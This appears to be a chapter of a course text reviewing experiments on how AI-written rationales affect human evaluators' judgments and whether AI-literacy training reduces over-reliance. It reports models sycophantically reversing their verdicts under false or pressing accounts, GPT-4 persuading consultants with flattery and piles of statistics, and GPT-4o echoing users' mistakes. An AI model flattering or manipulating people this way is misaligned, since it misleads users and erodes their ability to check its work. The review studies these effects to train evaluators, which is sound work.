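Lane and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 does not properly reason. Whether or not they were right, a course could not responsibly extend that claim to the models of late 2026. By then, AI had solved open problems in mathematics with proofs that a computer checked step by step. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, so text that merely resembles a proof fails. Even if the process is called pattern matching, evaluators can no longer use that label to predict which tasks a model will get wrong.

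In Norman and colleagues' results, GPT-4o, from May 2024, picked the right response 67% of the time on a benchmark whose questions have correct answers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, did so 96% of the time. On a benchmark that measured agreement with human experts' preferences, they scored 83% and 85%. Models became much better at judging answers that can be checked, but hardly any better at predicting which answers experts prefer. Part of the reason is surely that experts disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can do.

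Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend describing AI systems by the capacities they have demonstrated, one at a time, instead of applying or rejecting all human terms together. This rule suits a course because it still applies when a better model is released, and the trainer only has to update the results.

### Differences that matter to an evaluator

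A model will argue for either side on request. Wu had 15 models choose the better of two answers and give reasons, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always corrected this false account. But in one case, DeepSeek-V3 called an answer "unhelpful and repetitive", then accepted the false account and praised the same answer as focused and clear. When Wu instead described the choice correctly and pressed the models to change it, the median rate of change across 13 models was 91.4%. Wu did not put people under the same pressure, so how much models differ from humans is unknown.

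A persuasive case for "fail" is therefore weak evidence to a screener if the model would write an equally persuasive case for "pass". She can ask for one and compare them. She also learns little when the model backs down after she objects. Its persistence isn't much of a guide either. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when it was the model's own, but not when the researchers attributed the same answer to another model.

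A model also repeats its mistakes across every case it handles. If one screener at a foundation wrongly believes that text-message services never last, she marks down only the few such applications she reads, and a colleague may overrule her. If the foundation's model makes the same error, it marks down every such application. Running the model again doesn't help much. If three people each err independently on 20% of cases, their majority will be wrong on about 10%, but the majority of three runs of one model that repeats its errors will still be wrong on close to 20%.

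Using a second model to check the first is a weaker safeguard than it looks. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a different kind of system that outputs probabilities and writes no reasons. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. On graded criteria, the AI judges agreed more with one another than with the human ratings. They also mostly gave lower scores than people did, so some of the apparent shared error may reflect stricter grading by the AI judges or an unwritten convention among the human raters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different companies.

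If employers use models that share the same biases, the same applicants could be rejected everywhere. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The share of applicants whom all ten rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Some of this increase is welcome, because the trained models were better at matching skills to jobs and so agreed more often about who was weaker. But eight of the ten also became less likely to choose older applicants. Human employers discriminate too, but Bone and colleagues cite earlier research showing that the amount varied widely between firms, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly could try another.

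An evaluator can have a model read an application afresh with one detail changed, which she can't do with a colleague who remembers the original. If a "fail" on the tuberculosis project turns into a "pass" once someone removes the bullet points or the founder's university, she has found an influence that the rationale may not have mentioned. Repeating each version a few times helps her check whether the verdict changed by chance.

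## Experiments on how rationales change people's judgments

A rationale that leaves out what drove the verdict might still help an evaluator, for instance by pointing to a real weakness she had missed. To test whether rationales help, researchers give people the same cases with and without them and compare the answers. The researchers usually know the right answer, which nobody did at MIT Solve, so they can see whether the rationales moved people towards it or away from it.

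### Arguments about common sense

*Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-written arguments shift people's judgments on common-sense questions, which they can answer without AI help. The researchers took 100 questions from two collections used to test AI models and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o then wrote an argument for and an argument against each answer. One question asks where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The correct answer is the bedroom, and the argument against it was that many people share a bedroom.

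An argument of this kind mentions circumstances that would make the answer more or less likely if they held, but it adds no evidence. People rated each answer from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading an argument for it, an argument against it, or both. The researchers compared the resulting 3,000 ratings with 1,000 from an earlier study without arguments. The table averages the two collections.

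| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.38 | 1.85 |
| For the answer | 3.88 | 2.84 | 1.04 |
| Against the answer | 3.00 | 1.91 | 1.09 |
| Both | 3.53 | 2.32 | 1.21 |

Arguments against an answer had the largest effect on people's plausibility ratings. Ratings of correct answers fell the most, by more than a point. People also found a correct answer less plausible after reading an argument in its favour. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes it sound doubtful. The length of an argument was almost unrelated to how much it changed people's ratings.

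People who read GPT-4o's argument for or against an answer rated correct and wrong answers closer together than people who read no argument. Some of this narrowing may come from comparing different raters at different times. Arguments against an answer also narrow the gap because wrong answers that start near the bottom of the scale can't fall far. Neither point explains why correct answers got lower ratings when GPT-4o argued for them.

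A "fail" rationale is an argument against an application, and a model can write one for nearly any application. Suppose a screener reads that there is little evidence that clinics want the text-message service. Before giving this much weight, she should ask whether the same is true of the applications she has already passed. If so, the criticism may be accurate without being a reason to reject this one.

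### Explanations, sources and planted faults

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effect of explanations from that of links to sources. They gave 308 Americans hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answer appeared alone or with a one-paragraph explanation, three links, or both.

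| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Own answers correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

(People agreed more with the wrong answers at first because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

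Kim and colleagues stress that explanations raised agreement with wrong answers as well as right ones. The rise was larger for right answers, though, so people did slightly better overall. Sources did more good, since they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Using the pooled shares, d' goes from −0.33 with nothing to −0.17 with an explanation and 0.15 with sources. (A negative d' means that people accepted wrong answers more readily than right ones.)

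People clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where sources were available. Those clicks may account for much of the gain, since 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when a source contradicted it. When an explanation appeared next to the links, agreement with wrong answers went back up from 68% to 77%. Explanations also satisfied people's curiosity, whether or not they were true. Without sources, adding an explanation reduced the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28% when Theta was right, and from 65% to 28% when it was wrong.

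A screener already has her source, the application. She needs the dull skill of checking the part the rationale refers to, even when the rationale has made checking feel unnecessary.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied less on these explanations than on consistent ones. But the researchers had not planned the contradictions, and the three questions may differ from the other nine in other ways.

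Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted faults on purpose, and in matters of judgment. They showed 800 people a picture, a description of an everyday situation, and a verdict from an AI on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. The standard for the verdict was what most people had said about the situation, which is about as close to a right answer as a subjective criterion gets. This is how often people reported an error in the reasoning:

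| Fault in the reasoning | Verdict matched the majority view | Verdict went against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

Missing steps were by far the hardest to notice. This makes sense because readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but they can notice an omission only if they already know what belongs there.

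Park and colleagues conclude that people examine reasoning less carefully when they agree with the verdict. People reported far more faults when the verdict went against the majority view, but they also reported faults in sound reasoning nearly seven times as often, so most of the change looks like general suspicion. For missing steps, d', which measures how well people distinguish faulty reasoning from sound reasoning, was about 1.25 when the verdict matched the majority view and 0.56 when it didn't. I wouldn't rely heavily on those figures, since an argument for a verdict most people reject may deserve some suspicion even if each step looks fine. Still, telling evaluators to be tougher on rationales they agree with might only make them report more faults in sound and faulty reasoning alike.

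Tone also mattered. Adding words such as "clearly" and "without doubt" lowered the share of people who reported an error from 38% to 31% when the verdict matched the majority view, and from 62% to 52% when the verdict went against it. These averages seem to include rationales with sound reasoning, so confident wording may have made people less willing to report errors whether or not there were any. Hedged wording ("perhaps", "it seems") made almost no difference compared with neutral wording. This slightly weakens the case for Lane and colleagues' suggestion that designers make rationales more tentative. Doing so might undo the effect of an overconfident model, but there is little evidence here that it would make readers more alert than neutral wording does.

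### More persuasive wording, same accuracy

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) predicted in advance that more persuasive rationales would do more harm, as we would expect if rationales work by persuasion. Their results did not support the prediction.

Researchers asked 320 people to judge 20 cases each. Half the people judged whether a secondary-school student would pass a class, from facts such as study time and absences, and half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 70% of cases. Some people saw only the prediction, while the others also saw an explanation generated by GPT-4o in neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive language. After each case, people learned the right answer.

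The type of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy. However, people followed the prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. The increase for somewhat persuasive explanations narrowly missed significance, and the increase for extremely persuasive ones was smaller, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting.

This finding counts against the idea that a model's rhetoric is the main danger, but it fits the MIT Solve result better than it first appears to. Screeners there also followed GPT-4's recommendations to fail applications on subjective criteria more often when it gave reasons, but the experiment didn't vary how persuasive those reasons were. Perhaps most of the effect comes from giving any orderly reasons at all, and polish adds little.

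Accuracy can also hide changes in how people rely on a model. Suppose a model is right on 70 cases out of 100, and an explanation makes people follow it 5 percentage points more often whether it is right or wrong. They gain 3.5 correct decisions and lose 1.5, so their accuracy rises by 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. But they also catch fewer of the model's errors. Marusich and colleagues found something like this when they looked at right and wrong predictions separately. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, so people were worse at telling the two apart than when they saw the prediction alone. The analysis was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

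Persuasive explanations may have had other drawbacks. People took much longer over extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only after the full text had appeared. About 30% of the people who saw the prediction alone or a neutral explanation did better than GPT-4o, compared with 23% of those who saw persuasive explanations, though that difference could be due to chance.

*Explaining Too Much?* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 559 people solved ten logic problems like those on American law school admission tests. Adding a summary of the AI model's reasoning to its answer raised people's trust in the model but did not change their scores.

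### Attitudes to AI and the errors people catch

In the emissions study, Beck and colleagues surveyed people's attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task, and 1,230 of them went on to check the figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors. The researchers did not assign these attitudes, so making an enthusiast more sceptical might not make her a better checker.

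The researchers did randomly assign three other conditions, including a bonus and the accuracy of the first three AI figures. Offering half the workers £0.75 for finishing in the top 10% for accuracy had no meaningful effect. Making the first three figures either all right or all wrong did not change how people treated the other seven. This is a reason to doubt that exposing people to a few failures will make them more cautious, although these workers had to notice the failures themselves.

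Extra work made people less willing to reject the AI's figures. Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures, both right and wrong, and their overall accuracy hardly changed (68%, compared with 66% for the rest). A foundation that asks screeners to justify overruling the AI, but not agreeing with it, should expect them to overrule it less often, whether it is right or wrong.

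In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a piece of student work that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. They told half the teachers that this mark came from a colleague and half that it came from an AI. A checklist showed which of the work's five answers were correct. For some teachers four were correct, so the work deserved an 8 and the existing mark was harsh. For the others only one was correct, so it deserved a 2 and the existing mark was lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's own mark was from the deserved one, so a teacher who kept the 5 would be 3 points off.

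| Suggested mark | From a colleague | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (deserved 8) | 1.38 points out | 1.58 points out |
| Lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 points out | 1.81 points out |

Teachers corrected harsh marks at least as much as lenient ones, and under both labels the lenient marks ended up further from what the work deserved. Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they believed that an AI had given them. Goulas and colleagues put this difference at 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, while the raw averages differ by 14%. For lenient marks, the difference between the labels could easily be due to chance.

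On average, the teachers viewed AI marking unfavourably, rating their willingness to let AI grade at −1.0 and its ethical acceptability at −1.3 on a scale from −5 to +5. Nearly half nevertheless used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way."

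This result may be consistent with the emissions study, despite seeming to be its opposite, because the two studies made different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptics with enthusiasts, while Goulas and colleagues compared two labels within a group that was sceptical on average. A group can be wary of AI and still accept a strict AI mark, even if its warier members are better at checking AI output. The breakdown by type of teacher weakly supports this explanation. Teachers who were confident with technology deferred to the harsh AI mark, and those who weren't showed no clear sign of doing so.

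Goulas and colleagues think that harshness made the AI seem competent, but the evidence for this is shaky. Teachers answered the questions about competence after choosing a mark, and they rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios. They also saw no rationale, so the label had its effect without any explanation. For a course, the safer lesson is to have evaluators practise on severe verdicts as well as generous ones. Megalokonomou told Dolan that she is working on a programme to train teachers to recognise when their own judgment is likely to go wrong. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) also lists tests of "simple, low-cost interventions" among her future projects.

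### Arguing with the model

Screeners at MIT Solve could not reply to GPT-4. Lane and colleagues proposed letting evaluators question the AI, but a study of management consultants suggests that this can go wrong.

Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo and colleagues. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who were using GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many of the consultants tried to check the model's advice by asking it to clarify or justify itself. GPT-4 typically responded by defending its recommendation with more statistics. If a consultant kept pushing, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but kept its conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mix of logical argument, friendliness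 and claims to credibility. It would write "You are correct in your assessment" and carry on as before. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm people into overriding their own judgment.

Walsh doesn't report how many consultants changed their minds, or how many of those should have, so I can't tell how much of this is a danger and how much is just conversation. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, points out that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the exercise had a correct answer. He also remarks that language models imitate how people respond when told to validate an answer. That seems right to me, since the consultants who asked the model to justify a recommendation were asking for arguments in its favour, and they received them.

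In Wu's experiments, models mostly changed their choice when he pressed them to, while GPT-4 stuck to its answers when the consultants asked it to justify them. This difference may be partly due to the different models and tasks, but the wording of the challenge probably matters too.

The researchers advise companies to train staff to recognise the persuasive tactics, check facts outside the chat and ask the model for neutral answers. They also recommend having a second AI criticise the first, but this is less reassuring because models often make the same mistakes. Checking outside the chat seems the most useful. If the screener asks "Are you sure?", the model may simply argue its case again, but if she asks "Which page of the application says that the clinics have not agreed?", she can look up the page and know within a minute if it is the wrong one.

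### Why the results differ

The type of criterion explains less than the MIT Solve result might suggest. Every question in the Theta experiment had a right answer, and explanations still made people more likely to agree with wrong ones. The same happened when people predicted which students would pass. The researchers had the right answers in both cases, but people couldn't check the verdict while deciding unless they had a source, just as they couldn't when judging whether something was "good enough to deserve a review".

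So the better distinction seems to be whether readers have something to compare the reasons with and know how to make the comparison. Links and visible contradictions both helped. In the emissions study, people caught most swapped digits because they could see the correct figure in the table. They missed most of the errors that broke a reporting rule, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen, so seeing the rules evidently wasn't enough for people to apply them.

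The Greek teachers' results don't fit this account well. Their checklist practically gave them the mark, yet they still ended up well over a point away from it on average. Some may have thought that four correct answers out of five needn't mean 8 out of 10. Others may have chosen a mark between their own and the one they were given, as people tend to do with any number they are shown.

None of these experiments varied time pressure, so we can't tell from them how much it contributed at MIT Solve. Explanations can sway people without it, since they did so even when participants could take as long as they liked. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people followed AI advice more closely when time was short. In their own data, time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy. After controlling for other differences between workers, they found that slower workers were more accurate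 and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures.

Expertise may change how AI advice affects people's judgments, though not always for the better. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The trade outlet DHInsights describes another experiment, in which explanations did not make physicians significantly more accurate but did bring their confidence closer to how often they were right. A new screener has much less knowledge to check an explanation against than a physician who knows about the disease.

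An experiment on screening could test this directly. Researchers would show people the same "fail" verdicts on the same subjective criterion, and a random half would also see which page of the application each factual claim was based on. If that half overruled more of the faulty fails but no more of the sound ones, the improvement would come from being able to check the claims.

### Skills a course would have to teach

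Training should probably start with noticing omissions, because untrained people are worst at it and close reading won't reveal a fact that the rationale leaves out. The screener needs to make her own short list of what matters before she reads the rationale, because otherwise she is likely to look only for what it covers. If she has noted that the service already has 400 patients, she will see that the criticism of its prospects never mentions them.

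The screener also needs practice applying the criterion. The emissions workers had the rules and could not use them, so giving her a definition of "good enough to deserve a review" won't help much. She has to work through cases, see where her decisions differ from experienced colleagues', and try again. This practice has little to do with AI, and it may be the larger part of the job.

Tone and contradictions deserve less time. People already catch about half of the contradictions, or more, without training, and it isn't clear that people who ignore a confident tone get better at telling good reasoning from bad. A trainer could cover both in a few examples and use the rest of the hour to have the screener study the application and write down what she thinks before she sees the rationale.

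## Trials that taught some people about AI and not others

To test whether teaching helps, several teams have taught one group of people about AI, left a similar group untaught, and given both the same task. They ran these trials mostly in schools and on survey websites, and their results seem to conflict. Much of the conflict comes from the tasks, since people can do well on some of them by refusing all advice.

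### Four minutes of reading

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a text about ChatGPT on Estonian pupils in their last year of school. The text, which covered some of what Lane and colleagues want evaluators to understand, explained that ChatGPT is a statistical model that predicts the next token, described its errors and biases with screenshots of real mistakes, and gave tips for using it. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The comparison group read only the opening, a general introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths, which took 0.9 minutes.

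The 36 pupils then worked through eight maths puzzles with no time limit. Each came with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer and working, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Pupils could either use the answer or solve the puzzle themselves.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions out of 8 | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only (17 pupils) | 80.9% | 55.9% | 5.0 | 0.73 |
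| Full text (19 pupils) | 63.2% | 48.7% | 4.6 | 0.37 |

Over-reliance was 48.7% among the taught pupils and 55.9% among the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under-reliance was 36.8% among the taught pupils and 19.1% among the others, a difference less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). The text seems to have roughly halved pupils' ability to tell sound advice from faulty, as measured by d' calculated from these group averages.

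That result is tentative because there were so few pupils. Each pupil judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and the margin of error for the difference in d' is roughly ±0.7. The text may have done no harm, but a large benefit looks unlikely. The choice of puzzles also matters, since pupils made 31 of their 41 mistaken rejections on just two of the four right answers.

Puppart and Aru doubt that the text simply put pupils off ChatGPT, because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. The acceptance rates give some support to this view. If the taught pupils had been as skilled as the others and had only become stricter, they would have accepted about 35% of wrong answers when accepting 63% of right ones. They actually accepted 49% of wrong answers. But that gap would be much smaller if a few pupils had decided differently.

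The taught pupils said they had learned more than the comparison group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. They did not report learning significantly more about its limitations, although the text covered these at length. Perhaps they already knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but someone can know this and still not read the working. In one of the wrong answers, GPT-4o calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 pupils accepted its conclusion.

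The text did not slow pupils down either. Both groups took about a minute and a half per puzzle to decide whether to use the answer. Across the groups, pupils who took longer accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Puppart and Aru take the first correlation as a sign that over-reliance comes from fast thinking. But both correlations would appear if pupils hesitated before rejecting an answer, so neither is good evidence that slowing down improves judgment.

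### Earlier and more favourable results

Other short texts seem to have done better. According to Puppart and Aru, Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave people a five-minute text on AI and found less over-reliance and less under-reliance afterwards, which is consistent with better discrimination. Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, reduced over-reliance with a short text warning that an AI system performs worse on data unlike its training data. Puppart and Aru note that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way as ChatGPT.

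Unlike a general lesson, Chiang and Yin's text told people when to be careful. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) think this difference matters. Their paper, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviews experiments on how people respond to false information from AI. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but this did not change how the students responded to its diagnostic advice. Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. But when Cabrera and colleagues described where an AI system tended to fail, people checked its errors better and relied on it more appropriately in three tasks.

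That fits the Estonian result quite well. "ChatGPT makes reasoning errors" applies equally to all eight puzzles, so it gives a pupil no reason to reject the fourth answer and accept the fifth. A screener would learn more from hearing that her foundation's model often misses evidence that applicants put in an appendix. But someone at the foundation has to discover this first, and it may stop being true when the supplier updates the model.

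A very brief reminder can sometimes help too. In Bo and colleagues' experiment with logic questions, a reminder to verify was associated with better use of advice, while highlighting uncertain words mostly made people reject more of it. This evidence is easy to misreport, and two papers describe it differently, each with some basis. Puppart and Aru cite the experiment as a success for reminders, while *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites it as a case of interventions backfiring or pushing people from over-reliance into under-reliance.

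### Learning to resist a persuasive chatbot

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replaced reading with a game of about 15 minutes in which people play the part of a language model in training. Players first choose the next word in a sentence, as a model does when it learns from raw text. They then imitate good answers to questions, and finally pick which of two acceptable answers earns the higher reward. A wrong choice raises the player's "loss", the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Players also help produce a persuasive message about losing weight and see how models use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

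The researchers randomly assigned American adults to the game or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI, and 274 remained in the analysis. Everyone then chatted with a GPT-4o chatbot that had one of three aims: getting a donation to Save the Children, getting money for no particular cause, or steering people towards certain hotels. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among people who had played the game.

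The 42% is a reduction in the odds of giving in, which are the number of people who gave in divided by the number who didn't, so it doesn't mean that 42% fewer people gave in. In the comparison group, 32% of people agreed to hand over money for no cause, and cutting those odds by 42% would lower that share to about 22%. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%.

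A more serious problem is that refusal always counted as success, even when the chatbot was raising money for children. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the game may have built a general resistance. They are somewhat reassured by the hotel task, where players rated the chatbot as more truthful and more socially responsible than the comparison group did. This may not be reassuring, because the researchers coded slanted information as that chatbot's most common tactic, and a higher rating for truthfulness could mean that the players had missed it. Participants also knew that they would not lose any real money.

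It is unclear why the game worked. Players rated their AI literacy higher afterwards (55.2 against 51.4 on a scale of ten questions), but higher ratings were not associated with greater resistance. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the video also discussed AI's limitations. So neither self-rated knowledge nor distrust explains the effect. Producing a persuasive message may help people recognise one ten minutes later, which would have little to do with understanding how models learn. The trial can't separate these explanations because the game and the video differed in both subject and format.

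A much shorter lesson also made people harder to persuade. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some people read a four-sentence warning before talking to a chatbot about politics. It explained that language models can sound confident without being balanced, can be prompted to persuade, and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in people's attitudes by 48%. This was a reduction of about 2 points on a 100-point scale, because the chatbot had little effect on attitudes even without the warning.

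In the second experiment, some people also learned which position the chatbot would argue for, which made no detectable difference. Trust in generative AI overall did not fall significantly. Orchinik and Rand interpret this as a sign that the warning protected people specifically against political persuasion, but people can report trusting AI as much as before and still discount whatever it tells them next.

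Political attitudes are closer to subjective criteria than maths puzzles are, because there is no answer sheet for how much housing a neighbourhood should build. But the researchers had instructed every chatbot to change people's minds, so the warning was always accurate and people who resisted missed no impartial advice. Nobody told the screener's model to persuade her, though, and most of its criticisms may be fair. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning rather than more sceptical in general. The warning also appeared just before the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether anyone would remember it a few days later.

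### Recognising tactics and judging claims

Misinformation researchers have studied this difference between scepticism and discernment more closely. Much of their work concerns inoculation, showing people weakened examples of manipulation in advance so that they recognise the real thing. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything.

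*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies with 7,286 participants, in which inoculation taught people to spot emotional manipulation but did not help them tell true from false unless the researchers added a prompt to think about accuracy. An evaluator who has learned to notice flattery or unrequested statistics may have the same trouble, because these are features of a rationale's style, and a rationale in a dubious style can still contain a correct criticism.

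The most relevant new experiment, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), tested components of training separately. It randomly assigned American adults to five conditions, which included no briefing, a prompt about accuracy, and information about misleading strategies. Participants rated both true and false claims, so they could not score well by disbelieving everything. Learning about the strategies improved their judgement without making them more cynical. More people dropped out of the two groups that had to read about strategies (15%, against 8% in the others), but the researchers calculate that this would not reverse their main comparisons.

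Most of this evidence concerns posts and headlines that readers see once, with no case file to check them against. It gives decent support for pairing any lesson on rhetoric with a question about accuracy, such as "Is this true of the application?" It provides little information about how well evaluators would judge a long rationale that is only partly correct.

### Practice in questioning a model

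In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) taught for much longer and had people practise. They ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school for pupils aged about 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer may be wrong, and discussed common faults in answers as a class. Small groups then each received a goal and a prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

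Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with help from a chatbot, and so did pupils who had not attended the workshop. The final analysis covers 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 others. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, and nobody told the pupils this.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a complete prompt | 74% | 79% |
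| Used an incomplete prompt | 52% | 67% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59% | 28% |
| Average mark for final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop pupils became more selective mainly about the bad prompts, as they should have. Their d', which measures how well they told complete prompts from incomplete ones, was 0.53, compared with 0.28 for the other pupils, but that difference could be due to chance. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct.

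The clearest change was in follow-up questions. Clerc and colleagues suggest that pupils in both groups may have noticed about equally often that something was missing, but that the workshop made pupils more likely to act on it. That would be very useful in screening. If a screener suspects that the criticism "the plan for growth is vague" is unfair, her suspicion only helps if she then looks at the plan.

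There are two reasons for caution about the follow-up figure. It covers only incomplete prompts, so pupils who had learned to always ask another question would have produced it too. The workshop had also just encouraged pupils to continue the conversation when an answer fell short, so the test partly measures whether they followed that advice. The questions still seem to have been useful. Among workshop pupils, those who asked more of them wrote better answers, by around 5 marks out of 20, while the other pupils saw no such benefit.

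The groups were not random either, because the school's timetable determined which classes attended. One group may have had pupils who were better at science, or a science teacher who liked questions. The statistical tests treat pupils as separate individuals, although whole classes went to the workshop together, which tends to make results look more certain than they are. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. The study is encouraging, and somebody should repeat it with random assignment.

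Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, taught people about sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Sixty adults with little experience of chatbots ranked items by their usefulness in an imaginary emergency, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. They did this for two emergencies before the training and two after. The researchers scored the rankings against those of experts.

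Everyone watched a short video on AI that mentioned sycophancy, so the trial compares two kinds of teaching and has no untaught group. A second video then gave 28 people five general tips on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for the AI agreeing with them and got five tips aimed at sycophancy, such as leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

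After people received the specific training, GPT-4o became much less likely to put their mistaken items in exactly the same positions in its own ranking (the odds fell by about 74% relative to the other group). It still repeated their mistaken items about as often as before, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. The agreement in ordering had also started higher in the group that got the specific training, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

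GPT-4o gave worse advice to people who began with worse rankings. So an evaluator who can chat with a model should be careful about what she types first. If she writes "This one seems weak to me, do you agree?", she will learn very little from a "yes".

### Why surveys cannot settle the question

Enthusiasm for AI literacy comes partly from surveys in which people who know more about AI also use it more carefully. Puppart and Aru describe two examples. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) found that people with more background knowledge of AI tended to over-rely on it less and under-rely on it less. In Jacobs and colleagues' study (2021), clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it.

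Nobody assigned the clinicians their level of familiarity with machine learning, so the sevenfold difference doesn't show that a course in it would make the first group behave like the second. Those who had studied machine learning may also have read more research on treatments, felt surer of their own choices, or become interested in AI because they already distrusted it. Any of these could produce the difference even if knowledge of AI had no effect. A trial avoids this problem by choosing at random who gets the lesson.

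Careful use of AI may also produce AI literacy, rather than result from it. Hossain (2026), in *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers*, surveyed 382 students at an American university and sorted them by how they used AI in their writing. AI literacy predicted the type of reliance, while students' beliefs about the value and difficulty of using AI predicted the amount. Hossain concludes that teaching aimed at changing the type will not change the amount, or vice versa. But students who question what a chatbot writes are likely to learn about its faults by doing so, which may explain the link between literacy and type of reliance. Some students in the study described moving from dependent to more strategic use as they gained experience. The "dependent" students, presumably the ones a literacy course would most need to reach, made up only 4.5% of the sample,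 or about 17 students.

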